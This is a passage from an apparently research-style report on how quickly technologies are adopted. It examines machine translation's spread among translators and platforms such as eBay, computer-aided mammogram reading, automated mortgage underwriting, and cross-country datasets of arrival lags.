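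Ordinary text was much harder to translate. Pierce (1965), who chaired a committee that reviewed the field for the US government, described the Georgetown project's attempt to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work. People had to correct the output, and the corrected version took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary human translation.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines*, published by the National Academies in 1966, found little prospect of good automatic translation, and American agencies stopped funding most of the research. It also found that customers often waited for translations because of editing, production and queues between steps, so faster translating would not have helped them much.

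Machine translation succeeded in Canada on easier text. A research group at the University of Montreal had written rules for translating English into French, but they were too numerous to fit in any computer's memory and, according to Kittredge (1981), still incomplete. The group therefore turned to weather bulletins, which use a small vocabulary and repeat the same types of sentence, and delivered a system called METEO to the government in 1976. According to *The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982), regular operation began in May 1977, and translators were closely involved in the system's development. METEO passed sentences it could not analyse to a person.

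By the early 1980s METEO was translating over 11,000 words a day, according to Macklovitch (1984), or about 4 million a year. That was equivalent to about 1.5% of the 276 million words that Canada's federal Translation Bureau translated in 1981–82. METEO had taken over most of one narrow job within a few years, but it did not expand beyond it. The same group's project to translate aircraft maintenance manuals ended in 1981.

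Most professional translators first got help from translation memory, a different kind of program that became a commercial product around 1990. It stores each finished sentence next to the original and looks for close matches in new text. Suppose last year's manual for a pump includes "Press the green button to start the motor." If this year's pump has a red button, the program finds the old translation and the translator changes one word. The reused translations are as good as the translator's earlier work, but the program is little help with sentences unlike any it has stored.

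Free translation websites appeared in the late 1990s and at first used rule-based systems. Google Translate, launched in 2006, used statistics instead. Google's software went through a huge collection of human-translated sentences and counted which phrases in one language usually matched which phrases in the other. It then picked the combination that was most probable as a translation and most like natural writing. Readers could usually get the gist, although the grammar was often wrong.

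Google switched its translation service to neural networks in 2016. A neural system converts the whole sentence into numbers, then produces the translation one word at a time, using the entire original and the words it has already produced. Google reported that its neural system made about 60% fewer errors on average than its older statistical system when people rated translations of simple sentences. Large language models also produce text word by word, but they are trained on far more than translations, and users can give them instructions about tone or terminology.

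Language models have overtaken specialised systems in at least some tests. According to VoxBooster (2026), a software vendor's blog, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall in the 2025 WMT, the field's main annual contest. Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL) acknowledged in *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026) that AI had improved much faster over the past year than the institute had expected. It added that the usual warning about poor results in non-European languages is probably out of date for a growing number of those languages.

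### Why readers adopted it before translators

A clumsy translation is good enough for someone who wants the gist of a foreign web page, because the alternative is usually no translation. In 2012, when Google Translate was still a statistical system, Google already counted more than 200 million people a month using it on the web. A professional translator needs a much better draft, one that takes less time to correct than a new translation would take to write.

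Suppose a translator normally spends three minutes on a sentence. Checking the machine's version against the original takes one minute, and a bad version costs another three because the translator has to start again. If b is the share of sentences that are bad, then

average time per sentence = 1 + 3b minutes

The machine saves time only if b is below two-thirds. If b is 80%, the translator spends 3.4 minutes per sentence and would be faster without the machine, much as Georgetown found in 1962. If b is 20%, the average is 1.6 minutes, which saves nearly half the time. Even with a perfect machine, the translator spends one minute checking each sentence as long as the customer wants a person to take responsibility for the result.

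The break-even point also depends on the text. If a sentence in a contract takes two minutes to check, machine translation saves time only when fewer than a third of the sentences it produces are bad. Translators of contracts should therefore adopt it later than translators of hotel reviews, even if both have the same software and know equally well what it can do.

### What translators and agencies report

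The best series on professional use of machine translation comes from the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS), which trade associations, a university network and a European Commission group run every year. The table combines ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) with earlier results from the book chapter *The status of post-editing in the language industry*.

| Use of machine translation | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
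|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agencies' projects | over 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of freelancers' work | – | – | 54% |
| Freelancers who use it by choice | – | 58% | 69% |
| Freelancers who use it by choice in at least half of projects | – | 16% | 29% |

The chapter describes the 2023 figure as a share of businesses, but it seems to belong to the same series as the later shares of projects. Assuming it does, the growth from 2023 to 2025 implies a takeover time of about ten years if every project eventually involves machine translation, or between five and six years if use levels off at 60% of projects.

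In the 2025 results, the share of organisations using machine translation stopped growing, but the share of projects in which they used it rose by ten percentage points. A forecaster who counted only the organisations with the software would have wrongly concluded that adoption had stopped.

About 24% of freelancers' projects arrived with a machine draft, the same share as in 2024, so clients did not force this growth on freelancers. In about another 30% of projects, translators chose to use machine translation themselves.

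These figures are less reliable than the American surveys of computer use. Only 179 agencies and 654 freelancers answered in 2025, mostly from the small-business end of the European market, and ELIS Research warns that the answers are unverifiable opinions. The mix of respondents also changes. Agencies with revenue of €1 million to €5 million fell from 36% of the sample in 2024 to 26% in 2025, and this shift could account for some of the apparent growth.

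Changes in the question matter even more. Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022* found that slightly over 70% of freelancers used machine translation in 2022, more than the 58% in the table for 2024. But the 2022 figure covers any use, and half of those freelancers used it only occasionally. Translation memory was more common than machine translation. In 2014, a survey by the industry group TAUS found that 39% of respondents had machine translation somewhere in their workflow. That is a share of respondents rather than of projects, so it does not show that use fell between 2014 and 2023.

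The evidence for 2026 is mostly qualitative. The new edition of ELIS, as quoted by CIOL, describes a transition that is "uneven and progressing at different speeds across the market". Almost every British agency now uses AI, though some use it far more than others, according to the agencies' trade association (ATC, 2026).

Surveys of companies that buy translations disagree widely. A survey by DeepL, which sells machine translation, found that 35% of businesses still translated entirely by hand (TechIntelPro, *DeepL 2026 Language AI Report*, 2026). At about the same time, another vendor, Crowdin, found that only 2.6% of enterprises used neither AI nor machine translation, according to VoxBooster. The two companies probably surveyed different kinds of business, and each has a product to sell, so neither figure is a safe estimate for businesses in general.

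### How much of the work is correction

Post-editing means correcting a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. It is only part of machine translation use, since a translator may instead use the machine for a difficult sentence and write the rest unaided.

*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) collects the available figures. In a French survey from 2022, 57% of translators refused post-editing because it was dull or badly paid. Post-editing made up about 20% of business for those who accepted it, or roughly 9% across all respondents if their businesses were of similar size. In a British survey from 2025, post-editing averaged 23.5% of translators' work. Almost two-thirds of respondents put it at less than a quarter of their work, but nearly a fifth put it at more than half.

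The figures of 9% for France and 23.5% for Britain come from different markets, so they don't show a trend. The British average is almost the same as the 24% of projects that reached European freelancers with a machine draft. Perhaps translators call the work post-editing when a client supplies the draft, and translating when they generate it themselves.

Bowker and Rodrigues also surveyed members of Quebec's translators' association in November and December 2025. The 175 people who completed the questionnaire mostly agreed that their work was moving towards post-editing, and many had lost work to AI. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29% were considering it. British translators seem less worried. In a survey by the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI, 2026), 66% expected to stay in the profession for at least five years. The questions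 differed, however, and translators with a grievance may have been more likely to answer either survey.

Human checking remains normal even among heavy users. Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* describes a 2025 trade survey in which 90 to 98% of those who used machine translation or language models did at least some post-editing. Slator thinks a lack of confidence now holds back adoption more than a lack of capability. The two are hard to separate for legal or medical texts, because clients can't trust the output without some way of knowing which sentences are wrong.

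### eBay switches on a translator

Trade surveys leave out text that nobody would have paid a person to translate. At ten cents a word, translating a ten-word item title costs a dollar, which is too much for a seller with thousands of cheap items that may never attract a foreign buyer.

In 2014 eBay added a machine learning system that translates searches and item titles in real time, according to ITIF's *AI-driven machine translation increased eBay’s international trade by 18 percent* (2018). A shopper in Mexico could search in Spanish and see the titles of American items in Spanish, and the seller did not have to do anything. eBay had previously used Microsoft's translator. With the new system, the share of translated titles that expert raters accepted rose from 82% to 90%.

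The launch was a good natural experiment because eBay introduced the system for some languages before others. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018) compared the change in American eBay exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America after the launch with the change in exports to other countries. It estimated that the system raised the quantity exported by 17.5%, assuming that exports to both groups of countries would otherwise have followed similar trends.

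In the later journal version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the increase at 10.9%, which is still large for such a modest improvement in translation quality. In MIT's *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, Brynjolfsson compares it to making the world 26% smaller, since distance discourages trade in these goods. The effects were also larger where translation should matter more, such as for items with longer titles, so an unrelated boom in Latin American shopping is an unlikely explanation.

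As with Hollerith's tabulator at the Census Office, full adoption needed only one organisation's decision, and every shopper who used the language got the new system at the same time. NBER's *AI Improves Translation, Facilitates International Trade* points out that eBay could easily fit the system into its existing business. The sales figures show that shoppers benefited quickly, but they don't measure how long adoption would have taken if each seller had to choose a program and learn to use it.

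### Translators' jobs

Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, examined whether machine translation affected translators' employment in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as a phone app. The app was available everywhere, but people used it more in some places than in others. The full paper, by Llanos-Paredes and Frey, compares 695 local labour markets and finds that the number of translators grew less where people used Google Translate more.

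A one-point rise in the use of Google Translate was associated with about 0.7 points lower job growth for translators. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) puts the total at about 28,000 fewer positions, mostly jobs that were never created rather than dismissals. Demand for foreign language skills in other occupations also fell.

Places with heavy use of Google Translate also differ in other ways, such as in their numbers of immigrants or tourists. Frey and Llanos-Paredes therefore repeated the analysis with an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use the app but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. The result held up. A harder problem is that translators can work from anywhere. If a company in Denver stops hiring a translator who lives in Miami, a comparison of local markets will wrongly assign the loss to Miami. Local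 use of a free app also mostly measures use by casual readers, who would not have hired a translator.

National figures fit the same timing. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, growth in the number of American interpreters and translators nearly stopped around 2010, their pay began to fall relative to the average around then, and more recently their number has dropped. But 2010 also came just after a deep recession, and the count includes interpreters, who translate speech. If demand for interpreters held up better, the combined figure understates the fall among translators.

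Evidence from job advertisements looks more favourable. *Not lost in translation*, a study for the OECD, tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019, the years in which neural systems arrived. Lightcast, the company that supplied the data, reports in its summary, *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), that translation apps had not reduced the number of advertisements. That doesn't contradict Frey and Llanos-Paredes, because vacancies can hold steady and still be fewer than they would have been without the apps.

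Government employers have reacted late and in different ways. Canada's Translation Bureau had about 1,800 employees in the early 1980s, when METEO was already running, and official bilingualism had almost quadrupled its workload in 13 years. The bureau now plans to cut its staff by 25% by 2030, more than half a century after METEO started running. The European Union was still looking for new English translators in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *‘The focus is finding people from Ireland’* (2026). This is partly because Brexit left Ireland as the main source of native English speakers with EU citizenship.

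### One slow diffusion or several fast ones?

Some evidence suggests that machine translation spread in several fast diffusions. Once METEO's creators had found text it could handle, the system went from delivery to regular operation in about a year, then stopped spreading. eBay's shoppers got better machine translation as soon as the company introduced it. Machine translation of general text came later because correcting the output cost more than translating by hand. These cases fit the threshold model, with rising quality driving adoption as falling prices did for adding machines.

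The trade surveys also fit a small early wave with statistical systems, followed by a steeper one with neural systems, better than a single curve. Extended backwards, the ten-year curve for agencies' projects gives a share of only about 1% in 2014. Yet 39% of the TAUS respondents already had machine translation in their workflow that year. Even if they used it for only a tenth of their work, the share would have been about 4%. The comparison is rough, however, because TAUS and ELIS questioned different people.

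The evidence that machine translation spread in one slow process is strongest after 2016. Six years later, half of the freelancers who used machine translation did so only occasionally. If neural systems had simply crossed a threshold, professional use should have jumped within a year or two, since the software was cheap and translators knew about it. The data on agencies' projects begin too late to show whether ChatGPT changed the pace.

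Later generations of translation technology also depended on earlier ones. Translation memories left agencies with millions of paired sentences, which statistical and neural systems learn from. The same programs gave translators a place on the screen for suggestions and got agencies used to paying less for sentences that were partly done. Neural translation therefore needed less complementary investment than it would have in 1990. It took nine years to reach half of agencies' projects, and would probably have taken longer without those decades of earlier work.

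On balance, the evidence suggests that machine translation spread separately for each combination of text and user. It became worth using for weather bulletins in the 1970s, web pages around 2000, item titles by 2014 and much commercial text after 2016, but may still not be worth using for many contracts. Added together, these separate adoptions look like one slow curve, as adoption by offices of different sizes did in the model of a falling price. The slow growth after 2016 suggests that habits, pay and trust delayed adoption by some years within each type of text.

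The table gives the lag from four possible start dates to the same end point, half of European agencies' projects in 2025.

| Start date | Lag in years |
|---|---|
| 1954, Georgetown-IBM demonstration | 71 |
| 2006, launch of Google Translate | 19 |
| 2016, neural systems | 9 |
| 2022, ChatGPT | 3 |

For people whom the old generation of a technology could not serve, the adoption lag should be counted from the arrival of the new one. For professional translators of general text, 2016 is the most reasonable start date. Counting from ChatGPT's release gives a lag of three years, which is misleading because agencies were already using machine translation in over 30% of projects by the 2023 survey, and much of that growth must have come before language models.

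The right generation of the technology to count from is much easier to identify in hindsight. In 1954, Dostert had a working demonstration and a plausible estimate of the rules still missing, but a forecaster who counted from that year would have been wrong by decades. The time and cost of correcting the output were a better guide than the demonstration, and the Georgetown project had measured both by 1962.

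## Mammogram reading and mortgage underwriting: administrative records of fast uptake

In American breast screening and mortgage lending, a few large organisations could make new software worthwhile for thousands of clinics or lenders at once, whereas each translation agency decided for itself when to use machine translation. Clinics and lenders were using software for expert judgement on most mammograms and mortgages within about five to ten years. The records are better than those for translators, because insurance claims and loan purchases provide data on individual mammograms and mortgages.

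### A second look at mammograms

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In screening, radiologists examine images of apparently healthy women and decide whom to call back for more tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searches the same images for signs of cancer, mainly masses and tiny calcium deposits, and marks suspicious areas. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved CAD for mammograms in 1998.

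According to *The Current State of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging and Nuclear Medicine*, the FDA required radiologists to read the images before they saw any marks from computer-aided detection (CAD). They then looked again at the areas CAD had marked. They could not dismiss a suspicious area they had found just because CAD had not marked it, so the software did not reduce their reading. At best, it could replace a second radiologist in clinics that would otherwise have used one.

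Most of the software's marks were false alarms. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reported an average of 2.8 marks per case in a test on 120 cases. At that rate, screening 1,000 women would produce about 2,800 marks, but only about five of the women would have cancer. In another study, cited in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

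### Medicare pays extra

Fewer than 5% of potential users adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) at first, according to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*. Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, then began to pay more for mammograms read with CAD, and was doing so by 2002, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. The table combines figures from *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* and *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology*.

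| Year | Population | Share using CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Digital screening mammograms | 5% |
| 2008 | Medicare patients' screening mammograms | 74% |
| 2012 | Digital screening mammograms | 83% |
| 2016 | Facilities offering digital mammography | over 92% |

These figures cover populations that differ too much to form a single curve. The last figure, for example, counts facilities instead of mammograms. The two figures for digital mammograms imply a takeover time of seven to nine years, depending on whether the ceiling is 90% or 100%. CAD took ten years from FDA approval, but only about six from 2002, to reach about three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms.

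The extra payment could make CAD profitable for clinics whether or not it helped patients. If Medicare pays $10 more per mammogram, a clinic that reads 5,000 Medicare mammograms a year with a CAD system costing $30,000 a year gains $20,000 a year. The threshold model therefore predicts rapid adoption. Clinics were also replacing film with digital images in these years, which made CAD easier to use, so payment may not explain all of the growth.

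### No gain in accuracy

Early studies were encouraging. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes one in which radiologists found 41 cancers on their own and 8 more after looking at CAD's marks, an increase of 19.5%. The share of women they called back rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. But comparing the same radiologist before and after seeing the marks can only show cancers gained, not whether radiologists read less carefully the first time because they know help is coming.

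Lehman and colleagues avoided this problem in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015). They compared mammograms that radiologists read using CAD in everyday practice to mammograms read without it. The study covered 271 radiologists and 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
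| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screenings | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The study was not a randomised trial, so clinics with CAD could have differed from the others in ways that hid a benefit. But some radiologists read mammograms both with and without CAD, and they found a smaller share of cancers with it. Two earlier studies led by Fenton had also found no benefit. In the first, which used data from 1998 to 2002, radiologists were less accurate overall with CAD. In the second, published in 2011, radiologists using CAD called back more healthy women without finding a larger share of cancers. CAD was costing over $400 million a year in the United States.

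Newer AI systems learn what to look for from large numbers of images, while older programs relied on features that engineers had chosen. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested a newer system in a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, the AI system estimated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas, and only high-risk mammograms went to two radiologists.

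Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that cancers appearing between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The difference is only about 11 women and could be due to chance. The trial is strong evidence that AI can replace much of the second reading and find more cancers at screening, but it doesn't yet show that fewer women develop cancer between screenings.

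American clinics widely adopted the older software before anyone had evidence for it comparable to the Swedish trial. After that trial, Gommers and colleagues concluded that AI-supported screening "may be considered for implementation in clinical practice", according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

### Deciding who gets a mortgage

When someone applies for a mortgage, an underwriter judges how likely the borrower is to repay it. In the early 1990s American underwriters still did this mostly by hand. They checked each application against fixed limits, such as debt payments of no more than 36% of income, and used their own judgement in borderline cases. Lenders often sold the loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to buy mortgages. Many lenders followed these companies' rules even for loans they planned to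 keep.

Some early programs copied human underwriters. Countrywide, a large lender, introduced one in 1993 with rules based on how its own experts made decisions. In *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019) describe this approach as a dead end. Underwriters' intuition was hard to turn into rules. It was also not very reliable, because defaults are so rare that one person sees too few to learn from.

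Freddie Mac instead used records of past loans to estimate how much each characteristic of a borrower or loan affected the risk of default. Credit scores, which summarise how reliably a person has repaid other debts, predicted default well, but the ratio of debt payments to income predicted it poorly. Before Freddie Mac put its method into software, it gave underwriters a one-page worksheet that added up points for risk. A loan with 15 points or fewer passed. Foote and colleagues use the worksheet to score hypothetical loans, including these two.

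| | Loan A | Loan B |
|---|---|---|
| Loan as a share of the home's value | 90%: 0 points | 90%: 0 points |
| Credit score | Over 790: -16 points | 640: +17 points |
| Debt payments as a share of income | Over 50.5%: +30 points | Below 32.6%: 0 points |
| Total | 14 points (pass) | 17 points (fail) |

Under the old 36% limit, loan A would normally have failed and loan B would have met the income test.

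Freddie Mac released its underwriting software, Loan Prospector, in 1995 after a pilot the year before. If the program returned "accept", Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. If it returned "caution", a human underwriter had to examine the application and could still approve it. Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter at about the same time, but the first versions mostly automated the company's existing rules.

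### From a pilot to most loans

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, collected the share of each company's purchases that went through its own system.

| Year | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 22% | 36% |
| 1999 | 39% | 50% |
| 2000 | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 59% | 62% |
| 2002 | 60% | 60% |

Freddie Mac's automated underwriting system reached half of the company's mortgage purchases four years after its public release, and Fannie Mae's took about five years. Assuming a ceiling of 65%, growth from 1998 to 2000 implies takeover times of about 5.5 years for Freddie Mac and 3.5 years for Fannie Mae.

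These figures come from annual reports, but in 1999 Freddie Mac gave a much higher figure, over 75%, in the trade press. Companies' claims about their own software therefore need as much checking as Burroughs's advertisements did. When the share levelled off at around 60%, the other 40% of loans were not necessarily underwritten by hand, because both companies had agreed to buy loans that some large lenders had assessed with other systems. Counting lenders' own systems, about two-thirds of all home mortgages went through automated underwriting by 2002, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006).

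Loan Prospector processed 40,000 loans in 1995, according to *Automated Underwriting*, a paper by Freddie Mac staff (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003). Mortgage Daily's *9.5 Million Loans Underwritten by Loan Prospector in 2003* gives 8.2 million for 2002 and 9.5 million for 2003. Most of the 2003 increase came from a boom in refinancing, in which homeowners replace their mortgages with cheaper ones. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems gained little market share that year, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Automated Underwriting Dominant in 2003, but GSE Systems Gain Little Market Share*.

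A refinancing boom helps explain the jump in 1998. In the first half of 1997, less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either system. Lenders had complained about fees, training and the difficulty of connecting the software to their other systems. Freddie Mac claimed savings of $300 to $650 a loan, according to American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*, but a Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in late 1995. Neither company accepted the other's results, so a lender who wanted to compare offers had to pay for both systems. The software became much more attractive when applications surged in 1998, because lenders would otherwise have had to find and train many more underwriters quickly.

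### More accurate, but only slightly faster

Freddie Mac tested its method on about 1,000 loans that it had bought from one lender and later suspected of breaking its rules. Human underwriters took six months to review the loans and approved about half. The approved loans became seriously delinquent slightly more often than the rejected ones. Gates and colleagues report that the 1995 version of Loan Prospector would have approved 45% of the loans, and that this group's serious delinquency rate was about a fifth of the average. The 2000 version would have approved 87%, with a delinquency rate 30% below average.

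This is much better evidence of accuracy than anyone had for CAD, although it comes from the company that made the software. The sample was also unusual, because it consisted of loans that another underwriter had approved and an inspector had then questioned. Reviewers may do better on ordinary applications.

The software could assess an application in minutes, but borrowers did not get their homes much sooner. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early users of Loan Prospector with similar lenders and found that the time from application to closing fell by 3.6 days. Rejected applicants got their decision 11.3 days sooner. Foote and colleagues found a much larger drop in processing times for refinancing between 1995 and 1998, but few loans went through the new systems for most of that period, so other technology must have contributed. They found no such drop for home purchases, probably because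 buyers and sellers choose a closing date that suits their move.

The new rules had a larger effect than the time saved. They let many people borrow more relative to their income, which helped push up house prices. By 1996, prices had risen about 1.8% more where lenders that adopted Loan Prospector early had a market share 4.4 percentage points higher. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan extrapolate to the whole country and estimate that the two systems raised house prices by 16% between 1993 and 2005. Their estimate relies on strong assumptions, including that later adopters had the same effect as early ones.

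Foote and colleagues attribute the housing boom of the 2000s mainly to expectations of rising prices. The disagreement is partly about how quickly lenders adopted the software. If they had all switched in 1995, its effect should have appeared well before the boom, but Johnson and Tzur-Ilan argue that gradual adoption better fits the timing of national price growth.

### What sped up adoption

In both cases, a large organisation gave its business partners a financial reason to use the software. Medicare paid clinics more when they used it, and Freddie Mac assured lenders that it would buy loans Loan Prospector rated "accept". Market power alone is not enough for fast uptake, since AT&T dominated American telephones and still automated slowly. AT&T had to rebuild its own exchanges, whereas Medicare and Freddie Mac could leave most of the installation to others.

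Standard inputs also helped. Screening mammograms are all the same type of examination, and credit scores reduced years of financial records to one number. Lenders still had trouble moving data between systems, which is one reason adoption was slow before 1998.

Keeping a person in charge made both kinds of software easier to accept, but it was not enough to make CAD spread. The FDA's rule that radiologists read each mammogram first was already in force when hardly anyone used CAD. Freddie Mac's software removed the human analysis from loans it accepted, while CAD added a step to every mammogram.

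Rapid adoption shows that buyers expected to gain from a technology, but the gain may come from a fee that has little to do with how well the technology works. Evidence against computer-aided detection (CAD) did not quickly reverse its spread. Radiologists still used it for most digital screening mammograms a year after Fenton's second study, and nearly all facilities with digital mammography still had it a year after Lehman's study.

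## Datasets covering many technologies and countries

Each history so far follows one kind of machine, usually in one or two countries. Economists have also collected data on dozens of technologies in more than a hundred countries. These datasets provide a much larger reference class and can show whether lags have shortened over two centuries. Their main drawback is that most measure only arrival lags, which end when a technology is first used in a country.

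The figures mostly come from the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) describes its coverage of 104 technologies in 161 countries over about 200 years, up to 2003. Some entries count equipment, such as tractors. Others count output, such as tonnes of steel from one type of furnace, or users, such as households with cable television. Few give the share of potential users who had adopted a technology, because calculating that share requires records of individual farms, firms or households.

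### Dating an arrival from the bend in a curve

National figures often begin years after a technology's first use, so economists estimate the arrival date from the way later growth slows down. Leaving out an adjustment for wages, the equation is

log of use = country's level + log of national income + steady trend + c × log(years since arrival)

Suppose c is 1 and income and the trend don't matter, so use is proportional to the years since arrival. A technology arrives in country A in 1980 and in country B in 1988, but figures for both begin only in 1990. In that year, use is growing by about 10% a year in A and 50% in B. By 2000, the rates have fallen to about 5% and 8%. The sharper slowdown in B shows that it started later, even though the data include neither arrival. If a third country also started in 1980 but always has a tenth as many machines as A, its growth rates match A's and so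 does its estimated arrival date. The difference in level is reflected in a separate estimate, the intensity of use.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, applied this method to 15 technologies and found an average arrival lag of 45 years. A longer draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), gives 47 years and explains the procedure. They first fitted the curve to American data to find the trend and c. They then held those two values fixed for every other country and chose the level and arrival date that fitted best.

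Steam and motor ships, dated from an American patent of 1788, are estimated to have arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Each arrival date is when a smooth curve would have had to start to match the country's later tonnage, not when the first steamship sailed under its flag. Japan's tonnage fits its curve badly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of the country's merchant fleet.

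For nearly a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, the curves gave an estimated arrival date more than ten years before the technology was invented. Some of the data were too noisy or started too late, and some came from African countries that had gone through civil war or decolonisation. Comin and Hobijn dropped these cases and a few others with imprecise estimates, which left 836.

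Later studies extended the method. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, used data from three countries instead of one to set the shape of the curve. They also tested the assumption that the curve bends the same way everywhere, and could not reject it for 94% of the combinations of technology and country. WIPO then added electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network. Its researchers started with a set of arrival dates, estimated the levels and trends that best fitted them, re-estimated the dates from those, and repeated the process until the results stopped changing.

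| Study | Technologies | Countries | Share of estimates kept | Average arrival lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn | 15 | 166 | 65% (in the draft) | 45 years |
| Comin and Mestieri | 25 | 139 | 65% | 42 years |
| WIPO | 31 | 139 | 57% | 41 years |

The three averages are close partly because the studies share most of their data, so they do not independently confirm one another. The lags average about 40 years but range from 2 years for 4G mobile networks to more than a century for steamships. In the 2008 draft, differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries account for 18%. For a forecaster, choosing the right kind of technology for comparison therefore matters more than choosing the right country.

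### Arrival lags fell, but gaps in use did not

Comin and Mestieri compared 17 rich countries with the rest of the world. They call the 17 countries Western, although the group includes Japan. The table shows what their fitted trends imply for technologies invented in three different years.

| Year of invention | Arrival lag, Western countries | Arrival lag, other countries | Other countries' intensity of use, relative to Western |
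|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

By 1980 new technologies were reaching poorer countries almost as soon as richer ones. But poorer countries used them much less, even after allowing for lower incomes. A technology can therefore reach a country 14 years after its invention and still be used very little there 30 years after its invention.

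The widening gap depends partly on how one measures use. Kenny and Yang (2022), in *Technology and Development*, updated the CHAT figures and mostly counted use per person, without adjusting for income. They found that poorer countries had largely caught up in technologies that people consume directly, such as vaccines and mobile phones, but had caught up more slowly and less completely in technologies that firms and farms use for production.

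WIPO reports that the average arrival lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure does not match the study's estimates. Only two of its technologies date from after 2000, and their average lags are 7 years (3G) and 2 years (4G). The average for all its technologies invented since 1950 is about 16 years, so the 15-year figure may describe that longer period.

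The study's estimate of intensity needs a similar correction. WIPO puts intensity of use in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones, but that average seems to include the advanced economies themselves, which are at 100% by definition. Excluding them lowers the figure to about 43%. The same correction lowers Comin and Mestieri's headline figure from 47% to about 36%.

For mobile networks, WIPO finds that developing economies have caught up, with an intensity of 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. These figures count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it, so they show only that companies have built the masts, which is the first step towards everyone having a smartphone.

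### American households

Household surveys come closer to measuring how long a technology takes to become common. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses a chart of the share of American households with technologies such as electricity, telephones and microwave ovens. For each technology, Epoch AI calculated how many years passed before 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households had it, then fitted a line for each threshold to see how that time had changed.

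The time to 70% fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. Extending the lines to 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, gives about 8 years to reach 10% of households, 10.5 years to reach 30%, 12 years to reach 50% and 13 years to reach 70%. (ChatGPT's early growth was much faster than that.)

The time it took products to reach 10% of households rose slightly, though with so few technologies the rise probably means nothing. All of the speed-up came after that point, and in the extrapolation the next 60 percentage points take only five years. A forecaster who expects every stage of adoption to shrink in proportion would therefore misread this trend.

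Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the way Epoch AI selected its cases. It kept only technologies that had reached all four thresholds in data ending in 2005, which excluded some, such as the internet. A technology from 1900 had 105 years to qualify, but one from 1970 had only 35. Suppose that in every decade half of new products take 20 years to reach 70% of households and the other half take 60. Among products from 1900, both kinds qualify and the average is 40 years. Among products from 1970, only the fast kind qualifies and the average is 20. The time to 70% would seem to have halved although nothing had changed. Epoch AI acknowledges the bias but thinks it doesn't substantially affect the conclusion.

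Other evidence suggests that part of the speed-up is real. WIPO describes a study by Van den Bulte of 31 electrical household goods introduced in the United States between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, a product could take over a decade to go from limited use to near saturation. By the 1980s, that time had roughly halved. Van den Bulte attributed the change to rising incomes, low unemployment and changes in the population, as well as to the products themselves. This study also measured adoption after a product had begun to spread, so it doesn't show that the early years became shorter.

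### Does technology spread ever faster?

The country data also have a cut-off problem, which is easiest to see in the longest lags. The table gives WIPO's estimates for nine technologies. The last column is the lag that only 1% of countries exceeded.

| Technology | Start date | Average lag (years) | Longest lag (99th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882, first commercial power station | 49 | 89 |
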